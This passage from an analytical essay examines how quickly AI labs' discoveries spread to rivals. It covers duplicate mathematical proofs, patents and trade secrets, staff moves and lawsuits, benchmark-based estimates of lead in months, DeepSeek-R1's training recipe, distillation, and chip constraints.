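Both sides drew on the same earlier mathematics. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, and OpenAI's paper cites them. Buckmaster also credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. A common source could explain the resemblance without any copying. Whether the two efforts were independent remains contested, and even on OpenAI's own account they were not in one respect, because OpenAI set its agents to work in response to the rumour. OpenAI's theorem also covers equations that the pair's August results did not, so anyone compiling a list of duplicate discoveries would have to decide whether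 this case belongs on it.

The pair had also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, on this work, a complication absent from the old lists. A firm that rents its models to scientists might learn what they are finding, or might rediscover it independently and be unable to prove it. If Buckmaster's suspicions are right, knowledge flowed to a leading firm in this case, whereas Hanson's argument relies mainly on knowledge flowing away from such firms.

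The two proofs on VP versus VNP look more like a true case of the same discovery being made twice. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the *permanent* of a large table of numbers, a sum much like the better-known determinant but without minus signs. Mathematicians regarded a proof as a step towards settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts that Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture on November 23 and OpenAI published one within hours, both with computer-checked versions.

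张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an article for a Chinese science newspaper, that the proofs were announced about four hours apart and share some ideas but differ at key steps. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) had a similar first impression, writing in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs seem to compress the calculation in some difficult way and then finish with diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the subject. Anthropic's proof gives a somewhat stronger bound on how many steps the permanent needs.

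The two papers prove different bounds and use different key steps, so it is unlikely that either company simply reworked the other's paper. The four-hour gap between them is weaker evidence of independence. A company with a finished proof has every reason to release it as soon as a rival publishes, so the two discoveries may have been weeks apart. Independence is plausible, but nothing in the published record establishes it. Both companies had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Port reports in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi* that OpenAI published first that time and Anthropic published a similar result a few hours later.

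The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, may be a false example of simultaneous discovery. Anyone relying on the first day's headlines would have counted two discoverers. Hours after Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a paper by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI and claimed to have proved the same thing. Claude's proof passed extensive computer checks, but TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people found possible problems in Masullo's.

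OpenAI and Anthropic "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptographic mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, according to their joint statement. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) dates the statement to December 5. Rivals have little reason to share credit unless both earned it, so the statement is some evidence that both companies made discoveries. But it doesn't say that they found the same weaknesses, and outsiders can't check because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates. The companies expect more duplicate discoveries, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar ones.

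The mathematical cases give Hanson limited support. They suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough in ability for either to solve many of the problems the other can, but they are little evidence about the hundredth-best AI company. Solutions to famous open problems are also unusually easy to duplicate, because everyone knows the question and a computer can check the answer. A method for training better models doesn't answer a well-known question in this way. Its discoverer may not recognise its value until after an expensive experiment, and rivals may not know there is anything to look for. Still, every AI company wants cheaper training and more capable models, and all of them are running experiments to achieve this.

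A rival that discovers the same training method still needs the chips to use it on a large scale, and it may lack the many small improvements that make the method worthwhile. Edison's competitors, similarly, had light bulbs but not his power station in Manhattan.

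## Can patents and secrecy keep a discovery exclusive?

Bell and Gray filed their telephone papers on the same day, but Bell got the patent, which let him exclude competitors for 17 years. A patent can turn a lead of hours into many years of exclusivity, even against a rival who copied nothing. If AI companies could protect their main discoveries this way, simultaneous invention would do little to hold a leader back. Outside a few industries, though, firms have long relied more on secrecy and getting to market first than on patents, and AI companies seem to do the same.

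### The patent bargain and the trade secret

Levin and colleagues describe a patent as a bargain. The inventor publishes how the invention works and in return may stop others from making, using or selling it for a limited time, now normally 20 years from filing. Patent offices usually publish the application after 18 months, so rivals can study the invention long before they may use it. Each country grants its own patents, so an American patent has no force in China.

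Independent invention is generally no defence against a patent. If one bakery patents a way of making dough, a competitor that develops the same method on its own must still stop using it or pay. The exceptions are narrow and include an American one for firms that had already used the method commercially for at least a year.

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids theft and breaches of confidence, but a rival may still work out the secret independently or by taking the product apart. A secret can therefore last anywhere from a few days to a century. A rival who discovers it independently may even be able to patent it.

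In the earlier example, five independent rivals ended a firm's exclusivity after a year on average. A patent would let the firm stop all five from using the discovery for most of two decades, unless they could reach the same result by a slightly different route.

### What copying costs

Rivals can usually find a legal way to copy a new product. Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of imitation costs in 1981. They studied 48 new products from firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Rivals had already copied 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. On average, a legal imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original and took about 70 percent as long. These figures cover every step from research to setting up production, and the cost includes getting around any patent.

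Imitation costs varied widely around the averages. For about half the products, the imitator's costs were either below 40 percent of the innovator's or above 90 percent. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had specialised know-how, gained from making related products, that no patent discloses.

Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. If they did so at a constant rate, the average patented product went about 4.4 years without being imitated, much less than the patent's full term. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised a rival's cost of copying by 11 percent, with increases of about 30 percent in drugs and about 7 percent in electronics and machinery. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and quicker, because the firm would have had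 to disclose what it was keeping secret.

### What research managers say

In two large surveys, American manufacturers reported how they protect their innovations. In the 1983 Yale survey, Levin and colleagues asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business to rate each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new products, patents scored 4.3 and secrecy 3.6, while lead time scored 5.4 and good sales and service 5.6. For new production processes, patents scored lowest, at 3.5, and secrecy scored 4.3.

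*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports the 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey, in which 1,478 research laboratories gave the percentage of their recent innovations that each method had effectively protected. The table compares the two surveys' results for new products, though the surveys define some industries differently.

| Industry | Patents, Yale score (1 to 7) | Patents, Carnegie Mellon | Secrecy, Carnegie Mellon | Lead time, Carnegie Mellon |
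|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 6.5 | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| Medical equipment | 4.7 | 55% | 51% | 58% |
| Semiconductors | 4.5 | 27% | 60% | 53% |
| Aircraft | 3.8 | 33% | 55% | 58% |
| Communications equipment | 3.6 | 26% | 47% | 66% |
| Computers | 3.4 | 41% | 44% | 61% |
| All industries surveyed | 4.3 | 35% | 51% | 53% |

Patents work well for drugs because a court can easily check whether two molecules are identical. It is much harder to decide whether parts of two complicated machines do the same job in substantially the same way. The managers in the Yale survey said the most important weakness of patents was that rivals could legally "invent around" them.

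Patents do slow rivals down, however. Levin and colleagues also asked how long it would take to duplicate a major new product. In 15 of 129 lines of business, the typical answer for an unpatented product was more than three years or never. For a patented product, that was the typical answer in 57. The managers also thought that typically only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. That fits the AI industry, where few companies can afford the largest training runs, and it suggests that a leader has only a handful of rivals to worry about.

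Secrecy seems to have become much more important between the two surveys. In 1983 it did not rank first or second for protecting new products in any of the 33 industries that both surveys covered, but in 1994 it did in 24 of them. Cohen and colleagues could not explain the change. They compared rankings because the surveys used different scales, so the size of the shift is uncertain. One chemical company executive asked whether a patent would "teach our competitors and give the shop away", and about a quarter of the laboratories said that having to disclose information was the main reason they had not patented their latest unpatented invention.

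Neither survey covered software companies, and both are decades old. But *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) found a similar pattern in a nationally representative sample of American firms from 2008 to 2015. On average, firms considered patents on inventions less important than trade secrets, trademarks and copyrights.

Many firms patent anyway, partly to have something to bargain with. A telephone or a chip contains many patented parts with different owners, so its maker needs permission from competitors and gets it by offering its own patents in exchange. An electronics manager told Cohen and colleagues that a company with ten good patents pays one with fifteen for the extra five. These exchanges spread technology among established firms and leave out newcomers with nothing to trade. If AI companies traded patents this way, the leaders might stay close together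 while everyone else fell behind.

### Opening Bell's patents

AT&T, the telephone company that grew out of Bell's patent, later provided a test of how much a dominant firm's patents hold others back. In 1950 its research arm, Bell Labs, which had already invented the transistor, employed about 1 percent of America's scientists and engineers. That made it a real counterpart, within one country, to the imaginary firm with 1 percent of the world's research effort.

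In 1949 the American government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The Defense Department considered the company vital and lobbied against a break-up. The suit ended in 1956 with a settlement, called a consent decree, that kept AT&T whole but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, count 7,820 patents that became free to use, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force.

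The researchers compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents that belonged to other firms. In the first five years, the decree increased citations of Bell's patents by 17 percent, or about 1,000. Most of the increase came from new companies and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32 percent, compared with only about 6 percent for large, old companies. AT&T built less on its own patents afterwards, but not by enough to cancel the gain.

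Anyone could already read these patents before 1956. The decree gave other firms permission to use Bell Labs' inventions, and the 17 percent measures the effect of that permission, as far as patent citations can capture it. It doesn't measure the effect of forcing a laboratory to reveal its secrets, which could be much larger. Estimates for other patents vary widely. Watzinger and colleagues mention a study that found a 50 percent increase in later innovation after courts struck down patents, and a study of gene patents that found no effect.

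In the version they published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues confirmed that the whole gain came from outside the telephone equipment industry. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so competitors could now use Bell's designs but had hardly anyone to sell to. The transistor spread faster in electronics, where AT&T did not control the customers. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chipmaker Intel, called the suit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry.

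Bell's competitors in telephones had the ideas and permission to use them but still did not catch up, which counts against the claim that a lead fades once ideas spread. A company that learned all of a leading AI laboratory's methods might also fail to catch up if the leader had already secured the chips or the customers.

### Patents on AI

Patent law excludes mathematical theorems, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have patented its proof of Valiant's conjecture. Whether software can be patented is less clear. The US Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that an abstract idea does not become patentable just by being run on an ordinary computer. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), an appeals court rejected patents that merely applied standard machine learning to a new kind of data. European law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", but allows patents on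 some technical uses of them.

A real improvement in how a model works has a better chance. Google holds an American patent on the transformer, the design its researchers published in 2017 and nearly all large language models now use. If Google had enforced the patent aggressively and the courts had upheld it, Google might have kept OpenAI and Anthropic out of the market or charged them heavily. Google isn't known to have sued any rival developer over it. OpenAI has said it will use its patents only defensively.

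Suing over a training method would be difficult because a rival uses the method inside its own data centres, and the finished model may show no clear trace of it. Cohen and colleagues give the same reason why manufacturers place little value on process patents. A rival that is sued may also search its own patents for grounds to countersue. A patent often takes about two years to obtain, and the method may be out of date by then. However, managers in the Yale survey did not consider fast-moving technology a major weakness of patents in their own industries.

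Chinese organisations lead in AI patents, with China accounting for nearly 70 percent of the world's grants in 2024–2025, according to *AI's Economic Winners*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. CFR cautions that a large number of patents does not necessarily mean a large impact. A Chinese patent also does not let its owner stop a company from training a model in California.

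Automated research may make patents even less useful. American courts require a human inventor, so a company whose AI makes a discovery with little human help may be unable to patent it.

### Employees who leave

AI companies therefore depend heavily on secrecy, and many of their secrets are in the heads of people who can resign. Some employers outside California use non-compete agreements, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for a certain time after leaving. California has refused to enforce nearly all such agreements since 1872. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a researcher can leave one and immediately start at the other.

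A researcher who changes jobs may not take confidential files or reveal trade secrets, but recent lawsuits show how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* recounts that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former employee in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later. xAI accused former staff of taking confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. According to Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, xAI had by then pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but had not shown any misconduct by OpenAI.

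xAI's revised complaint came down to a presentation that one engineer, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that Li had disclosed how it trained Grok 4. On June 15, 2026 Lin dismissed the case for good, finding that xAI had failed to show either that OpenAI induced Li to misuse secrets or that Li revealed any in the presentation, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains a further part of the ruling that matters more for how knowledge spreads. Even if Li had disclosed secrets, xAI alleged only that OpenAI received them, and the law requires a company to actively acquire a secret, disclose it or use it. Lin also regarded questions to a new recruit about past work as a routine part of hiring. In July xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and OpenAI asked for more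 than $1 million in legal costs.

Apple has got further with a suit it filed against OpenAI on July 10, 2026, over devices rather than AI models. Apple alleges that a former engineer kept a company laptop, used a security flaw to get into shared folders after leaving, and downloaded dozens of confidential files. Hundreds of Apple employees had moved to OpenAI. At a hearing on October 14, the judge said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. OpenAI, which denies the allegations, then made a court-enforceable promise not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that OpenAI has in turn accused an employee who went back to Apple of sending more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts.

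The difference between the two cases suggests that the law protects documents better than know-how. A company can search laptops for stolen files and ask a judge to order their return. But a researcher who changes jobs will still remember that a certain training method failed, which could save the next employer months of work. Neither case is over, however, and the appeal could change what counts as acquiring a secret.

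Governments can also require companies to reveal secrets. California requires AI companies to disclose what data they use to train their models, and xAI has challenged that law. A district court declined to block it, and in July 2026 the state asked a federal appeals court to uphold that decision (Weld, 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). A description of the data reveals less than the data itself or the training method would, so the law reduces a company's secrecy only slightly.

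### What secrecy costs

A firm that tells outsiders nothing about its research loses their help. This is a disadvantage of secrecy even if, as a communications equipment manager told Cohen and colleagues, secrecy is cheap, as locks and confidentiality agreements are. Von Hippel found that engineers share know-how with people who can return the favour, so an engineer who is forbidden to answer questions will soon get few answers. Outsiders also can't correct or improve a method they have never seen. After Google published the transformer, researchers worldwide found ways to make it faster and cheaper, and Google could use what they published. But the paper also made Google's strongest competitors possible, so openness was not obviously the better choice.

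Secrecy also makes recruitment harder. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, and those who can't publish have less to show the next employer. They may want higher pay or go somewhere more open. After some American states gave employers stronger protection for trade secrets, individual inventors there became less innovative. One likely reason is that they had less to gain from work that nobody outside the firm could see.

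The largest cost of secrecy may be forgone sales. A bakery can sell bread without revealing its recipe, but customers who buy access to an AI model can study its answers, and a rival can train a model on them even if the contract forbids it. The surest way to prevent this is to use the model only inside the company. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year after running costs, holding it back for six months would cost $5 billion, a quarter of a $20 billion annual research budget. Hanson raised this objection to the secretive project in Bostrom's account. The objection is strong for a company that funds its research from sales. It is weaker if investors will cover the loss, or if the hidden model speeds up the company's own research enough to be worth more than the lost sales.

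## How quickly do AI companies catch up with one another?

On most tests in 2026, the best Chinese models and the best models that anyone can download are four to nine months behind the best American ones. The leading American companies are usually within about four months of one another. These leads are short compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests. But the figures cover only a handful of companies with a great deal of computing power, and only the models the leaders have released.

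### Measuring a lead in months

From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the world's best models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI compared the models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and counted back to the last date when the world's best model was not clearly better.

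"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. With a stricter rule, under which the open model's score simply had to be higher, the gap was six months. Another check gives a similar answer. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap amounts to:

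8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months of progress

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the two sets of figures partly measure the same thing.

The same conversion shows how close the American companies were in the spring of 2026. The table uses the highest scores in Epoch's data for each company's released models.

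| Company | Model | Released | Score | Months behind, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max | April 2026 | 150.2 | 7.9 |

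Each score could be wrong by several points, so the order of the four American companies is uncertain. The order also changes often. By these scores, Google took the lead on February 19 and OpenAI took it back two weeks later.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divided the history of language models into three eras. Using benchmarks from each era, they measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began it. For models that reason step by step, it took 8.5 months. For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, it took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that the time halves with each era, though three eras is a small sample for a trend.

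All of these methods measure the age of the leader's model that the follower now matches. The time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. Suppose a follower is 8 points behind a leader that gains 14 points a year. The follower is now where the leader was about seven months ago, but if it gains only 10 points a year, it will need almost ten months to get to where the leader is today.

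A backward-looking measure can also miss a sudden jump by the leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that in June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching an American model released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

### Why equal scores can hide unequal models

Some measurements show almost no gap between American and Chinese models. The *2026 AI Index Report*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, concludes that the difference in performance "has effectively closed". In March 2026 Anthropic's top model led by just 2.7 percent. According to Fortune (2026), this comparison uses scores from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

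A percentage of an Arena score means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If the top score is about 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, and the usual formula for such ratings turns that into a rate of wins:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40/400)) = 56 percent

People would therefore prefer the leader's answer 56 times in a hundred. By coincidence, voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, just as often, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI's small models do quite a bit worse than its large ones on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of knowledge. Two models can therefore get nearly equal votes on everyday questions and still differ greatly on difficult work.

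Estimates of the gap between AI companies can vary widely with the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V4 Pro model in April 2026, one day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with American models that were two months old, but a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put it about eight months behind.

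CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and a statistical program finds the values that best fit the results, assuming that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving.

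| Test | Available to the public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | yes | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | yes | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | yes | 81% | 74% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | no | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | mostly not | 79% | 46% |

Developers can practise for a public test, deliberately or by training on web pages that contain the questions. This is probably part of why V4 did relatively badly on the other two. But the public tests here are also easier for these models, and a test on which everyone scores over 90 percent can't show who is better. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

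Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, renewed the argument over how far Chinese AI companies trail American ones. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to a count by the blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that the estimated gap of six to eight months was out of date, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reports in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Only ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

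But Amodei's estimate was about the most dangerous hacking abilities, and K3 did much worse on those. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers tested the model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability for the best open model at six to seven months in October 2026.

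Two reports from the autumn gave very different pictures of the US lead over China. In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind on a benchmark called LiveBench, a record low, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might be growing to nine months. On the index it cites, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model had 47. Fable 5.2 was new, and the makers of the index had just added tests on which Chinese models did poorly, so some of the apparent change in the lead came from the change in tests. Estimates in months from private or difficult tests are a better guide to what a follower can do, and they mostly fall between six and nine months.

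### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, shows what such a gap consists of. Earlier chatbots mostly answered straight away, but o1-preview, released on September 12, 2024, first wrote out a long chain of thought, trying approaches and checking its steps. OpenAI's announcement attributed this to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI didn't publish the details of its training method, and it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, partly for competitive reasons. But rivals now knew that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training it needed.

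DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI previewed o1. According to Epoch AI (2025), o1 scored higher than R1 on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported both models' results. On the measure that Cloutier and colleagues use, R1 was still 12 points behind, and only an updated version in May closed the gap, so they put the lag at 8.5 months.

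The core of R1's training is simple enough to describe:

1. The model writes many answers to the same question, probably 64.
2. A program scores each one, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running the code.
3. Each answer's reward is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation.
4. The training makes answers with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely, and then moves on to new questions.

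If 16 of the 64 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a reward of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek used rewards like these to adjust its model roughly 8,000 times. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* describes the full recipe, in which this loop is one of four stages. Another stage trains the model on selected good answers.

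Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train and o1 ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek put R1's training cost at $294,000. But R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, whose main training run cost about $5.3 million by Epoch's estimate. Neither cost figure includes salaries or failed experiments.

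V3 was also most of the reason DeepSeek could move so fast. Reinforcement learning works much better when the starting model is good, because a model that never gets an answer right earns no rewards to learn from. DeepSeek had developed both V3 and the scoring method in step 3 before R1. This is another example of absorptive capacity, since a company without a strong model of its own could have read the same announcement in September and still had no comparable result by January.

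Anthropic may have been quicker. Epoch has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic rebuilt the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If so, it had presumably already been working on something similar. A small academic team did less well against AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team took seven months to approach AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and scored 80 where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90.

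DeepSeek published its method, so the idea spread much further. The AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025) that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. That includes work by companies with far more computing power than DeepSeek.

### Learning from a rival's answers

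OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denied. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called *distillation*. In the strict sense, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. A company that distils a rival's model usually sees only the finished answers, but these can be enough. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1. One with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) solved 73 percent of a set of competition problems, compared with R1's 80 percent, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion, solved 29 percent.

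Chinese researchers have described training their models on answers from American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents for a November 2026 investigation, which appears in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one case from 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because a Chinese team can ask an American model one expensive question and reuse the answer many times.

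In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

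The two sides also disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch's rough estimates fall between these positions. They suggest that distillation can cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability several times over, and by much more for a narrow skill. Developers can easily get enough data. The 800,000 examples from R1 come to about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of words, while Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens. But a student model still needs its own trial-and-error training to reason well across many kinds of task, and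 it is unlikely to surpass its teacher by copying the teacher's answers.

K3's uneven results are further evidence, though weak. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and according to The Decoder, K3's poor showing in the hacking tests fits the charge. A model trained on a rival model's answers might well be strong on familiar tasks and weak on those the rival model refuses to help with. But training a model to do well on public benchmarks would produce much the same pattern.

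A better test may be under way. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and American companies increasingly hide their models' chains of thought. If distillation is the main cause of the catch-up, Chinese models should now fall behind. But the United States tightened its limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, which could also explain a wider gap.

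### Staff who change companies

The xAI and Apple lawsuits suggest that companies can do little to stop people who move to a competitor from taking know-how with them. Such moves probably help American companies keep up with one another more than they help Chinese companies. Leading American laboratories pay more and have more computing power for experiments, and many are close enough together that people can change employers without moving house.

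Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian says leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do. Epoch finds a smaller difference for junior researchers, whose pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is about twice what DeepSeek offers after adjusting for the cost of living. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

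These figures are good evidence against a brain drain from the United States to China, but weaker evidence about whether ideas leak. If 13 researchers in a hundred leave, the loss of labour is small, but one well-informed person is enough to pass on an idea. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States.

### What rivals can't copy

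Followers need their own chips to use a leader's ideas. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, combined. Epoch doubts that followers can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Distillation gives them a several-fold gain, but most other ideas spread in both directions, and one that doubles everyone's training efficiency leaves the ratio at ten to one. Even a follower that learns everything on the day of a release needs perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leader continues to improve.

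Leaks don't remove the need for experiments either. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on the final training of their models, which they would hardly need to do if they could simply copy what works from their rivals.

Chinese companies have found ways around the shortage of chips. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asian data centres that use Nvidia's chips. After the United States tightened its rules on renting chips in 2026, Zhipu reportedly had to delay its releases. Chinese chips are not yet an adequate substitute. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion operations a second at low precision, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United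 States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that the number of advanced chips now limits it.

Some ideas are also more useful to a company with more chips. The transformer, for example, saves a larger fraction of the computing power as models grow. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed to train a small model and cuts it by nine-tenths for a very large one. If the inventor publishes it, a company with only enough chips for small models can do twice as much training with them, but a company that trains very large models can do ten times as much, so the gap between them widens. Nobody has shown that most improvements work this way. A shortage of chips can also make a company inventive, and several of DeepSeek's best-known methods save memory or computing power.

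Skill at running the machines also spreads slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips for 55 days, with the model split across them, so the chips constantly had to exchange data. Epoch calculates that without optimization, this exchange alone could easily have taken longer than 55 days. DeepSeek's engineers arranged for most of it to happen while the chips were calculating, but the chips still reached only about 23 percent of their theoretical speed. DeepSeek described its solution publicly, but another company would have to make it work on different machines.

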